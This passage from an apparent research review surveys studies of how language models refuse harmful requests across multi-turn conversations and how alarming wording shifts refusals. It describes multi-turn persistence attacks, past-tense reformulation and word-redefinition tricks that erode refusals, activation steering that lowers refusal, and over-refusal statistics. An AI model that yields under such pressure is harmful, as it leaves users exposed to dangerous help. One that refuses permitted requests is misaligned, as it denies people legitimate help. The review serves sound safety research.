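*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a large set of matched pairs. It contains 12,032 dialogues of three user turns, based on everyday photographs, and every dialogue also has a text-only version in which a description replaces the image. In half of the design, the opening turn states a harmful aim and two ordinary-sounding questions follow. The harmless version changes the opening and keeps the follow-ups. In the text adventure, for example, the player might first ask either how to break through the forbidden door or how to keep others from doing so, and then ask what the door is made of.

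Some pairs are inexact because the follow-up questions in the harmless version are only similar in structure. Liu and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest of them from late 2025. GPT-5-mini graded the replies from 1 to 5, for safety after harmful openings and for helpfulness after harmless ones. In a separate question, each model had to pick the user's purpose from four options. The table gives results for seven models.

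| Model | Safety after a harmful opening | Helpfulness after a harmless opening | Harmful purpose identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 4.15 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 94.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.76 | 3.66 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.57 | 2.78 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.85 | 3.65 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 2.27 | 3.19 | 80.0 |

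GPT-5.2 was cautious about the follow-up questions after harmful openings and helpful after harmless ones, which a model that judged each message by its wording alone could not do. Claude Opus 4.5 was also cautious after harmful openings, but it lost much of its helpfulness after harmless ones. GPT-4.1 identified the harmful purpose in 87.8 percent of cases on a multiple-choice question, yet scored only 2.85 for safety. That percentage may overstate how often GPT-4.1 detected the purpose while replying in the dialogue, since the question listed it as one of four options.

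The scores have two limits as a measure of the context effect defined above. Safety and helpfulness are scored on different scales, so subtracting one score from the other does not give the effect. Each dialogue also receives only one safety grade, so refusing the openly harmful first turn may raise the grade of a model that handles the later questions less well.

In the other half of the benchmark, the harm is never stated outright. The two versions of each dialogue share their first two turns but end with different questions, so that one builds up to something harmful and the other doesn't. The dialogues in the two halves aren't matched, but they allow a rough comparison between stated and implied aims. Nine of the 15 models scored higher for safety when the opening stated the aim. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 4.22 with a stated aim and 2.77 with an implied one, while Claude Opus 4.5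 scored 4.00 and 4.32. The direction of the difference for most models agrees with the results of Fu and colleagues, although the two kinds of dialogue differ in more than how openly the aim is expressed.

Liu and colleagues also added a defensive instruction to the prompts of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its safety score after harmful openings rose from 2.87 to 4.05, and its helpfulness score after harmless openings rose slightly, from 3.65 to 3.84. However, the share of cases in which it identified the harmful purpose fell from 76.2 to 54.0 percent. Safer replies evidently don't require better performance on questions about intent, which is a reason not to treat such questions as a direct measure of what guides a refusal.

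### When later turns make a request harmless

A model that follows context should also become more willing to help when the user explains an innocent purpose. *Useless but Safe?* tests this with a benchmark, CarryOnBench. It contains 5,970 scripted conversations built from 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. For each request, the researchers listed about 18 harmless pieces of information that would serve the user's real purpose, then measured how much of the list each of 14 models supplied.

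When the request came with no stated purpose, the models supplied between 10.5 and 37.6 percent of the list. When the same message also gave the purpose, they supplied about 25 to 72 percent. So the models had the information and held much of it back because of how they read the request. When the user explained the purpose later in the conversation, they supplied 37.0 to 75.2 percent, and all but one of the models supplied more than when they learned the purpose at the start.

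That last comparison favors the conversations, because the score adds up what a model supplies over several replies, while the other condition allows only one. A fairer comparison is with conversations in which the user kept talking but explained nothing, and instead objected to the refusal, rephrased the request or said something empty such as "I see". GPT-5.4 supplied 65.4 percent of the list when the user gave explanations and 42.8 percent when the user did not. The figures were 49.9 and 28.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 52.5 and 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Every model supplied more of the list when the user gave explanations, so the models do take them into account.

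In some of these conversations, the user also rewords the request in more innocent terms, and a model could respond to that alone. Turns in which the user only gives a reason, without repeating the request, are a better test. They raised the usefulness of the next reply by 16.4 points relative to the model's average, slightly more than asking again did (14.9 points). They also raised harmfulness less, by 0.32 against 0.84 on a five-point scale. Objecting to the refusal without giving a reason lowered usefulness by 7.1 points.

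Updating reduced safety by very different amounts. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which at least one reply scored 4 or higher out of 5 for harmfulness.

| Model | After the first reply | By the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4 | 65.0 |

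Longer conversations offer more chances for a bad reply, so some increase is unavoidable. But the sixfold to sevenfold rise for Qwen3-Next-80B suggests that it treated an innocent purpose as permission to answer the original request in full. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more help while mostly staying within what the purpose required. Conversations that began with a firm refusal ended with about the same average harmfulness as the others.

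### Persistence and earlier concessions

Safety can also decline when the meaning of the request never changes. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026) began each conversation with an openly harmful prompt. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing the same goal, and Llama Guard judged every reply. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

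The earlier figure of roughly 45 percent at depth 11 comes from one set of conversations, with Llama-3.2-3B and one prompt. The table shows the average percentage of safe replies for the study's two prompts, one on specialised medical advice and one on weapons.

| Model and prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
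| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

All six lines fall steeply within six replies and keep falling after that. The study used two prompts and one automated judge, so it doesn't establish how common this is across harmful requests. It does show that a model can refuse a request and later help with it while the same request is still in its context. A gap in safety training on literal requests probably doesn't explain the early part of this pattern, because the models recognised the literal request well enough to refuse it.

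As such a conversation continues, the model's concessions accumulate, the user repeats the demand, the text becomes longer, and some of the later messages are context-dependent requests. The study doesn't separate these influences.

CarryOnBench allows a rough comparison between persistence and explaining a purpose, because it includes conversations of the same lengths with and without explanations. In all 14 models, harmfulness rose more when the user supplied a new purpose than when the user merely persisted. For GPT-5.4 the increase was 1.3 points with explanations and 0.7 without, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 0.6 and 0.2. Persistence therefore had an effect even without explanations. It could matter much more in the long conversations, because the simulated users in CarryOnBench were far milder than the adversary there.

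A direct test would keep the user's messages fixed and replace the assistant's earlier replies. In the text adventure, the player could announce that "lamp" means the forbidden door and ask several times how to open it, while the assistant's scripted replies either clearly refuse or give small hints. If a model then complied only after the hints, the hints would explain its compliance. If it complied equally often in both versions, repetition or length would be a better explanation. A third version without the announcement would show how much redefining "lamp" contributes.

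### Questions and remarks from users in distress

Adversarial tests do not show whether context matters when nobody is trying to steer the model. For example, a person may disclose distress and then ask for a fact that could help them hurt themselves. Many people ask the same question out of curiosity, but the disclosure makes a plain answer dangerous.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) included messages of this kind in a test of language models as therapists. For each of five symptoms, a psychiatrist on the team helped write two messages with a clear criterion for a good reply. If a message asked for a dangerous fact, the model had to avoid supplying it. The models responded appropriately to about 80 percent of the messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, even with a system prompt based on clinical guidelines. Sixteen human therapists responded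 appropriately 93 percent of the time across all five symptoms. In some replies GPT-4o apparently recognized the distress, since it expressed sympathy and suggested professional help, but it still answered the factual question.

The experiment comes close to testing context-dependent requests, but the disclosure and the question share one message. No version omits the disclosure either, so we can't tell from the results how much it changed the answers. The models tested are also old by now. Moore and colleagues did place parts of real therapy transcripts before some of the messages. This made the replies slightly better, which again suggests that relevant context can help a model detect a danger.

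*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, November 2026) tests current models with information spread over a whole conversation. The researchers worked with three mental health support workers on nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks over 21 turns and makes five small remarks, such as mentioning poor sleep. The remarks come either all in the last message or one at a time, every fifth turn. The everyday messages are otherwise the same. The table shows the percentage of replies to the last message that met the standard set by the support workers.

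| Model | All remarks in the last message | Remarks spread over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both conditions. Only one lowered the standard for spread-out remarks, and only in one scenario. Yet four of the six models met the standard in at most 6 percent of the conversations with spread-out remarks.

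These figures need some qualification because Peart and colleagues scored only the last reply, so a model that had already suggested support at turn 11 and didn't repeat itself could fail. They also switched off the models' written reasoning, which had a large effect on implied goals in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Many replies that missed the standard still offered something, and GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71 percent of the conversations with spread-out remarks.

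Peart and colleagues suggest that the models differ because a company can write and test a rule for an explicit statement of crisis more easily than one for five remarks in passing. This resembles the literal-coverage explanation. It would also fit the weak results when all the remarks came together, since the user doesn't state a crisis in any of them. Alternatively, developers may give their models different instructions about whether to raise matters the user didn't ask about, so a model may put the remarks together correctly and still stick to the task.

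What a user disclosed earlier can still affect a chatbot's replies after the user changes the subject. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined the help the chatbot recommended, and then switched to medieval history. In 53.6 percent of the 2,550 conversations, the chatbot recommended help again after the switch. The messages about history were always the same, but the odds of another recommendation were about ten times as high when the user had disclosed an intention to act as when the user had disclosed a passive wish to be dead.

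The share of replies that recommended help ranged from 1.3 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 99.3 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The low figures don't prove that a chatbot lost track of the disclosure, because it could have responded in another way, such as asking about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in 0.7 percent of its replies after the change of subject, while GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 90.7 percent. A chatbot might also have stopped recommending help because the user had declined it.

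Other evidence supports the distinction between noticing distress and acting on it. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, reports a gap of 35.3 percent between the two across the models it tested. Even the strongest model failed to point the user to help in 15.9 percent of the conversations in which it recognised distress. In a case from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a Qwen3 model correctly described the danger a user had disclosed in earlier turns. When the researchers put this assessment into its system prompt, the model still wrote a reply that encouraged her.

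### What a difference between contexts can establish

If a model reliably responds differently to the same final message after two different openings, the openings caused the difference, but it is harder to tell which property of them mattered. Harmful openings tend to contain alarming words, and a model might respond cautiously for the rest of any conversation that contains one. It would then do well on matched pairs even though its responses didn't depend on what the user meant.

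A third opening that sounds alarming but is harmless would help. The player could describe a burglar in a novel who forces a door, then say that she wants to paint the door in the hall, and finish with the same question as the other two versions. CarryOnBench offers some evidence of this kind. The alarming request stays in the conversation while the user explains its purpose, yet the models become more helpful, so at least in those conversations an alarming phrase did not determine their behaviour for the rest of the conversation.

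The assistant's earlier replies create another difficulty. If the tested model writes them, it may refuse a harmful opening and answer a harmless one, so the two conversations differ in more than the user's words before the final message. A later refusal might then result more from the earlier refusal than from the user's aim. Prewritten replies, as in CoSafe, keep the versions alike, but they force the model to continue a conversation it might never have produced.

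When the context makes no difference to the model's reply, a dialogue test alone can't show where the failure occurred. To narrow it down, Peart and colleagues propose running the same conversations on one model twice, once with an instruction to attend to the user's wellbeing and once with an instruction to help only with the task. If the first instruction improves the replies to remarks spread across the conversation, the model must already have been able to use those remarks.

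None of these experiments varies the safety training data. GPT-5.2 could have been trained only on literal requests and still do well after openly harmful openings, as long as its assessment of the opening carries over to later turns. LLaMA2's poor results on CoSafe could come from a gap in its safety data or from difficulty following references in a long dialogue. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without context-dependent examples and test both on the same matched pairs.

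## Experiments that separate alarming wording from harmful meaning

In many dialogue tests, the earlier turns that make a conversation harmful also contain alarming words, so a model could do well by reacting to either the words or the meaning. Researchers can more easily vary one and hold the other fixed within a single message. They have added alarming words to requests, replaced alarming words with neutral synonyms, and put innocent-sounding introductions before harmful questions. The effect of wording on refusal rates ranged from none to nearly 50 percentage points across experiments.

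### Early signs of sensitivity to wording

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful counterparts with as little changed as possible. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent. Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. But Llama 2 also refused some questions whose harmless setting it recognised, including most of those about violence in video games.

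Models still over-refuse. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models each refused more than half of the biology prompts meant to be legitimate research requests, although the subject may have mattered more than any single word. Training can cause over-refusal. Kim and Kim added a refusal sentence only to training replies about a particular keyword, which made models refuse harmless questions containing that keyword more often. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models learn to refuse harmless phrases resembling parts of harmful training requests.

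Wording can also make a model refuse too little. In 2024, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* reported that many leading models often answered harmful requests put in the past tense, and that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense examples could prevent this. The result fits the literal-coverage explanation, because the models failed on a form that their safety data probably lacked, and adding that form to the data helped. However, a question about the past may be a question about history, so changing the tense can change the apparent purpose as well as the wording. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that grammatical form also affects harmless requests.

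### Changing one word at a time

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how much single words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They sampled ten replies to each version of a prompt. A judge model counted a reply as a refusal if the assistant said anywhere in the reply that it could not or would not do what the user asked.

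One experiment added a word for something harmful but unrelated to the request to 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. Adding the word at the end of the prompt raised each model's refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. The rate for the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 22 to 71 percent.

These prompts came from WildJailbreak's harmful section, so most of the extra refusals were probably not over-refusals. Zhang and colleagues had also filtered the prompts until a simple classifier based on word counts could not tell them from harmless ones. The models were therefore answering many supposedly harmful requests that contained few alarming words, and began refusing them when an alarming but irrelevant word was added.

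The added word may have changed the meaning of the request as the model understood it. When Zhang and colleagues added alarming words to harmless prompts, 98.6 percent of Qwen3.5-4B's refusals treated the word as part of the request. A model that refuses for this reason may be acting on a mistaken reading of the request. However, in a separate chat, Qwen3.5-4B could confidently pick out the stray word at the end of 267 of 321 prompts, and its refusals still rose by 33 points on those prompts.

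Replacing a word already in the request avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse and replaced one word with a synonym without harmful associations. This lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

They later repeated the experiment with replacements chosen separately for each model, and also tried replacements on harmful prompts. The table shows these results and those for the added word. The third column gives percentages, and the other numbers are percentage points.

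| Model | Rise after adding a word | Harmless prompts refused before replacement (%) | Fall after replacement, harmless prompts | Fall after replacement, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 33.1 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 38 | 62.9 | 24.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37 | 92.9 | 27.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46 | 93.7 | 23.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49 | 89.7 | 28.7 | 7.6 |
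| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 | 12.7 | 5.2 | 22.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 18 | 87.9 | 26.1 | 12.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 48.1 | 20.4 | 17.4 |

Refusals of harmless prompts fell least in absolute terms for Llama-3.2-3B, mainly because it refused few of them to begin with. It lost 41 percent of its original refusals, compared with 32 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

Many of these synonyms changed what the prompt requested. Zhang and colleagues used two models that had not done the rewriting to check whether each edited prompt still made the same request. For the edits behind the range of 3 to 28 points, the stricter model classified 61 percent as making the same request, and the more lenient one 79 percent. For the edits in the table, the figures were only 33 and 53 percent on harmless prompts, and 58 and 71 percent on harmful ones.

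When Zhang and colleagues kept only the edits that both models accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points in the original experiment. In the later experiment, it fell by 5 to 20 points on harmless prompts and by 1 to 10 points on harmful ones. These lower figures are better estimates of the effect of wording alone.

The fall in refusals on harmful prompts also overstates the loss of safety. The share of harmful replies, as measured by a separate classifier, rose by at most 4 percentage points, and by less than half a point for Qwen3.5-27B. A reply is labelled a refusal only if it explicitly refuses, so a model that stops saying "I can't" but steers towards something safe counts as no longer refusing. The replacement method also could not cover about a quarter of the harmful prompts, because the key word had no synonym free of harmful associations.

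Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words that suggest an innocent setting, such as education or fiction, and sorted them into six groups, none of which significantly lowered refusal. In CarryOnBench, by contrast, models gave more help when a user explained an innocent purpose. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but the contrast suggests that a single reassuring word isn't enough and that the user has to give an actual reason.

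### A direction shared by alarming words

Zhang and colleagues tested whether different alarming words affect a model through the same internal change or in unrelated ways. They combined each of 96 prompts with each of 24 word pairs, which matched a harmful word with a neutral word of the same length. For each combination, they ran the prompt once with each word added to the end and compared the hidden states just before the model began its reply.

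For prompt *p* and word pair *w*, let *h*ᴴ be the hidden state with the harmful word and *h*ᴺ the one with the neutral word. The difference is

*D*(*p*, *w*) = *h*ᴴ(*p*, *w*) − *h*ᴺ(*p*, *w*).

The subtraction removes what the two versions have in common, including the prompt itself and the mere presence of an extra word. Because every prompt meets every word pair, the differences can then be split exactly into four parts:

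*D*(*p*, *w*) = *μ* + *A*(*p*) + *B*(*w*) + *I*(*p*, *w*).

Here *μ* is the average of all the differences, *A*(*p*) is how far the average for one prompt departs from *μ*, *B*(*w*) is how far the average for one word pair departs from *μ*, and *I*(*p*, *w*) is what remains. In Qwen3.5-4B, the change common to all the harmful words (*μ*) made up 30 percent of the total squared size of the differences, and the part that depended on the word (*B*) made up 15 percent.

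Zhang and colleagues estimated *μ* from some prompts and words and tested it on others, because an average might fit only the examples that produced it. In 95 percent of the new combinations, the harmful word moved the hidden state along *μ* in the expected direction. Larger movements tended to come with larger increases in refusal (rank correlation 0.65).

To test whether the movement causes refusal rather than only correlating with it, Zhang and colleagues left the text unchanged and altered the hidden states at the last two tokens before the reply. When they subtracted 1.5 times *μ* from the hidden states for prompts with an added harmful word, refusal fell by 9 to 28 points across the eight models, undoing 41 to 92 percent of the rise that the word had caused. Adding the same amount to the hidden states for the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random vectors of the same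 length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

The direction matters for refusal, but it responds to more than alarming words. Zhang and colleagues compared harmless XSTest questions with harmful counterparts that contained the same alarming word. If the direction registered only the word, the two groups would have had similar values along it. Instead, a randomly chosen harmful question had a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one between 94 and 99.8 percent of the time, depending on the model. The same direction apparently responds both to a stray word and to what a word means in its sentence, so it may be a mistake to divide refusals neatly into those caused by wording and those caused by meaning.

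The experiment doesn't show where the direction came from. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety tuning, so pretraining could have produced much of it.

### Harm crossed with alarming wording

Kwon (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, using a two-by-two test that varied harm and alarming wording. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, and Kwon divided them by whether they contained words from a fixed list. The harmless prompts with alarming words came from XSTest, and those without came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Each of the four groups had 120 prompts. The table shows the percentage of each group that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused.

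| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 59 | 8 |

Harmful prompts without the listed words got exactly as many refusals as those with them. Alarming wording appeared to matter only for harmless prompts, which were refused far more often when they contained it. Kwon treats this 51-point difference as an upper limit on the effect of wording, because XSTest and Alpaca differ in more than vocabulary.

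A model that refuses everything in both harmful groups can't reveal a small effect of wording. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less consistently. It refused 66 percent of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59 percent of those without, but only 12 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words. In a regression with both factors, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming wording by about 1.7.

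With 120 prompts in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 7-point difference would run from about −5 to 19 points. The data are compatible with no effect of wording on harmful prompts, or with an effect as large as most of those Zhang and colleagues found.

Kwon compared AdvBench requests that contain listed words with those that don't, without editing any prompts. This avoids artificial phrasing but leaves other differences between the two groups. A request without a listed word may contain an equally alarming word that the list omits, or describe the harm so plainly that no single word matters.

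### Apparent risk and actual risk

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, changed whole sentences instead of single words. Each request in their benchmark, CB-Bench, has an introduction that sets how risky the request appears (semantic risk) and a question that sets how much harm an answer could do (outcome risk). Each risk can be high or low, so each of the 150 cases has four versions.

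In the text adventure, a player might say she is preparing a pleasant tour for visitors and then ask how to open the forbidden door. The apparent risk is low, but the actual risk is high. The reverse is true if she says she wants to smash every door in the castle and then asks what colour the one in the hall is. Wu and colleagues use "consequence-blindness" to mean following the apparent risk when the two differ, which leads a model to answer the first question or refuse the second.

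All 12 open models tested answered some harmful questions with harmless-sounding introductions and refused some harmless questions with alarming ones. Gemma-3-12B made the first error 68.6 percent of the time and the second 18.5 percent. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 17.9 and 64.6 percent. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length wrongly refused 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for the ordinary version, and wrongly answered almost as often as the ordinary version did.

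These rates alone don't prove that the introductions misled the models. A model that ignored both sentences and refused at random half the time would also make many errors of both kinds. Models that rarely made one kind of error often made the other, which suggests that the models differ partly in how cautious they are overall.

Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence with a probe. They trained it on hidden states from requests whose apparent and actual risks agreed, so it could have learned to recognise either, then tested it on requests where the two differed. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe identified the actual risk almost perfectly. The model's hidden states evidently encoded the actual risk, but its replies did not consistently reflect it.

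To improve the replies, Wu and colleagues built CS-Chain-4k, a set of 4,000 training examples whose replies first reason about the likely consequences of answering. A larger model wrote the replies, and a classifier filtered out the unsafe ones. For comparison, they made one set with ordinary safety reasoning and another with the reasoning removed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

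| Training | Harmful questions wrongly answered, CB-Bench | Harmless questions wrongly refused, CB-Bench | Questions answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.6 | 26.0 | 65.6 |
| No reasoning | 14.8 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| CS-Chain-4k | 16.7 | 53.2 | 70.6 |

CS-Chain-4k greatly reduced harmful answers and did better than ordinary safety reasoning on all three measures, but only by two to three points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on reasoning about consequences in particular. The model also wrongly refused 53 percent of the harmless questions on CB-Bench, up from 26 percent, even though it answered somewhat more questions on XSTest. With Mistral-7B, harmful answers fell from 70.1 to 20.0 percent and wrong refusals rose from 17.3 to 51.3 percent, while XSTest answers fell slightly. A model can evidently learn to answer questions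 that contain alarming words, like those in XSTest, and still refuse harmless questions that follow an alarming introduction.

Telling Qwen2.5-7B to consider consequences similarly reduced the share of XSTest questions it answered. Wu and colleagues found that the model answered 65.6 percent without any safety instruction, 50.0 percent when told to consider consequences, and 45.7 percent with a general safety instruction.

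### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between Kwon and Zhang and colleagues could come from how close the prompts were to being refused or answered. Suppose that a model adds the evidence of harm and the effect of alarming words into a score *s*, and refuses with probability

*P*(refuse) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

Suppose also that removing an alarming word always lowers *s* by 1. For a blunt request with a score of 6, the chance of refusal falls from 99.8 to 99.3 percent, which a test with 120 prompts would probably miss. For a borderline request with a score of 0.5, it falls from 62 to 38 percent, which is much easier to detect.

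Kwon's AdvBench requests resemble the blunt case, at least for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhang and colleagues chose prompts where a change in refusals would be detectable. They added words to prompts that every model had sometimes answered, and replaced words in harmless prompts that were hard enough to provoke refusals. Their largest effects therefore show how much wording can affect responses to borderline requests, and do not estimate its influence on typical ones.

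A ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also lowered refusal on harmful prompts that the models usually refused. But they deliberately replaced the most influential word in each prompt, whereas Kwon compared different prompts with and without listed words. When Zhang and colleagues excluded edits that might have changed the request, refusal fell by 1 to 10 points, close to Kwon's results of 0 and 7.

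Model size does not explain the disagreement well. In the Qwen3.5 family, the effect of replacing a word in harmful prompts fell from 19.5 points at 2 billion parameters to 7.6 at 27 billion. The effect of adding a word to harmless prompts showed no such decline and was largest in the 27-billion model. Kwon tested only models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, so greater scale can't explain his small effects. Larger models may recognise clearly harmful requests more reliably without becoming less sensitive to alarming words elsewhere. Neither study included closed models, whose developers may have done more to reduce over-refusal.

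Wu and colleagues' results are compatible with both studies. A bland introduction removes the alarming word and also supplies an innocent explanation, so it can plausibly change more replies than a synonym does.

### What remains after removing an alarming word

Kwon's result counts against the crude rule of refusing any prompt that contains a listed word, but not against the subtler rule of refusing any message that, read on its own, asks for harm. If a player asks how to get through the forbidden door instead of how to smash it, the alarming verb is gone but the goal is still clear, so *H*(*x* | ∅), as defined earlier, is still 1. A model trained only on literal harm could pass this test easily.

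Karne compared requests at three levels of explicitness and found that leaving the goal unstated reduced refusals more than softening the wording did. The blunt and direct versions both state the goal, while the indirect version only implies it. Gemma-4-31B answered about 9 percentage points more of the direct requests than of the blunt ones, and another 42 points more of the indirect requests. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and for 284 of these it answered only the indirect version. The boundary between blunt and direct is somewhat uncertain, because human annotators distinguished those two levels less consistently. The main results also held for Qwen3-32B.

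Even Karne's indirect requests contain enough information to reveal the harm. The question about opening the lamp does not, so a model could be completely unaffected by alarming words, pass every synonym test, and still fail on that question.

CB-Bench comes closer to testing context-dependent requests, because each question follows an introduction. But the introduction changes only how dangerous the request appears, and the question alone determines the actual risk. In a context-dependent request, such as the one about the caretaker's keys, the earlier material also changes the actual risk. A model that has learned to judge the question and discount the introduction might answer such a request.

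Wu and colleagues estimated which parts of the input most influenced the replies, and found that training on CS-Chain-4k had shifted influence from the introduction to the question. That should help when an introduction is misleading, but it could hurt when the introduction contains the information that makes the question harmful. They did not test the trained models on dialogues, so it is unknown whether this happens.

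A stronger test would cross Kwon's two factors in matched conversations that all end with the question about opening the lamp. An earlier turn would define "lamp" as either the forbidden door or the permitted window, and each version would come with and without an alarming but irrelevant remark. If the model refused only when "lamp" meant the forbidden door, with or without the remark, it would be using the earlier definition. If it refused whenever the remark was present and answered otherwise, under both definitions, it would be reacting to alarming words outside the message it had to answer.

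## What happens inside the model

Understanding a redefined word, recognising the harm and refusing are separate steps. Researchers have looked for each in the model's hidden states, mostly in separate experiments. Some experiments only measured the hidden states, which gives correlational evidence, because a signal can accompany a refusal without contributing to it. Others changed the hidden states and observed the effect on the output, which gives causal evidence.

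### How context changes what a word represents

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) gave familiar words roles unrelated to their usual meanings. They placed 16 words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they moved randomly between neighbouring squares, listing the word on each square they reached. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, only this list and had it predict the next word, so the model had to work out which words were neighbours from their order in the list.

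Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Once the list was long enough, the points formed a slightly irregular copy of the grid. To put a number on this, they computed

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ is the average hidden state for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. *E* is small when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. If two neighbours start 3 units apart and end up 1 unit apart, for example, their contribution falls from 9 to 1. *E* reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

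Park and colleagues checked two less interesting explanations for such results. *E* would be zero if every word had the same hidden state, but it never reached zero. The model could also have copied words that had followed the current word earlier in the list. The researchers calculated how quickly copying would improve the predictions, and the model's improvement followed a different curve.

The new arrangement was clearest in the later layers. When the words were arranged on a ring instead of a grid, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on almost opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

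Park and colleagues got a different result with strongly related words, the days of the week, which they put on a ring in scrambled order. The ordinary order of the week still accounted for the two largest patterns of variation in the hidden states, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the next day correctly under the scrambled order. A new use of a word can therefore guide a model's output while the old use remains more prominent in its hidden states.

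Most of this evidence is correlational, although in a preliminary causal test, changing the hidden states along the plotted dimensions did affect the predictions. The experiment also differs from telling a model that "lamp" means "door", because the model never received a definition in words. A definition contains far more information per token than a random walk, so the length of the list the model needed is weak evidence of how quickly it can adopt a stated redefinition.

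Such a change in geometry may not be necessary for a model to use its context. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the hidden states of successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path bends. If *v*ₖ is the step from one token's hidden state to the next, the bend is the angle

*θ*ₖ = arccos( *v*ₖ · *v*ₖ₊₁ ÷ (‖*v*ₖ‖ ‖*v*ₖ₊₁‖) ),

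which is zero when the path is straight. In a similar grid task with 36 words, the path through the middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-27B became straighter as the context grew, and the model favoured valid neighbours more strongly. Straightness and this preference had a correlation of 0.87 across five context lengths.

The relationship between changes in straightness and correct answers disappeared when Hosseini and colleagues gave the model eight questions with answers, followed by a new question of the same type. A researcher who relied on one geometric measure could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had not used a redefinition, when it had used it in a way the measure does not capture. The model had only been pretrained, with no safety tuning, so the results concern the use of context in general, not refusal.

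### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens to the model's input after the user's message, marking where the message ends and the reply begins. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated these tokens in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* after noticing that models refused far fewer harmful instructions without them.

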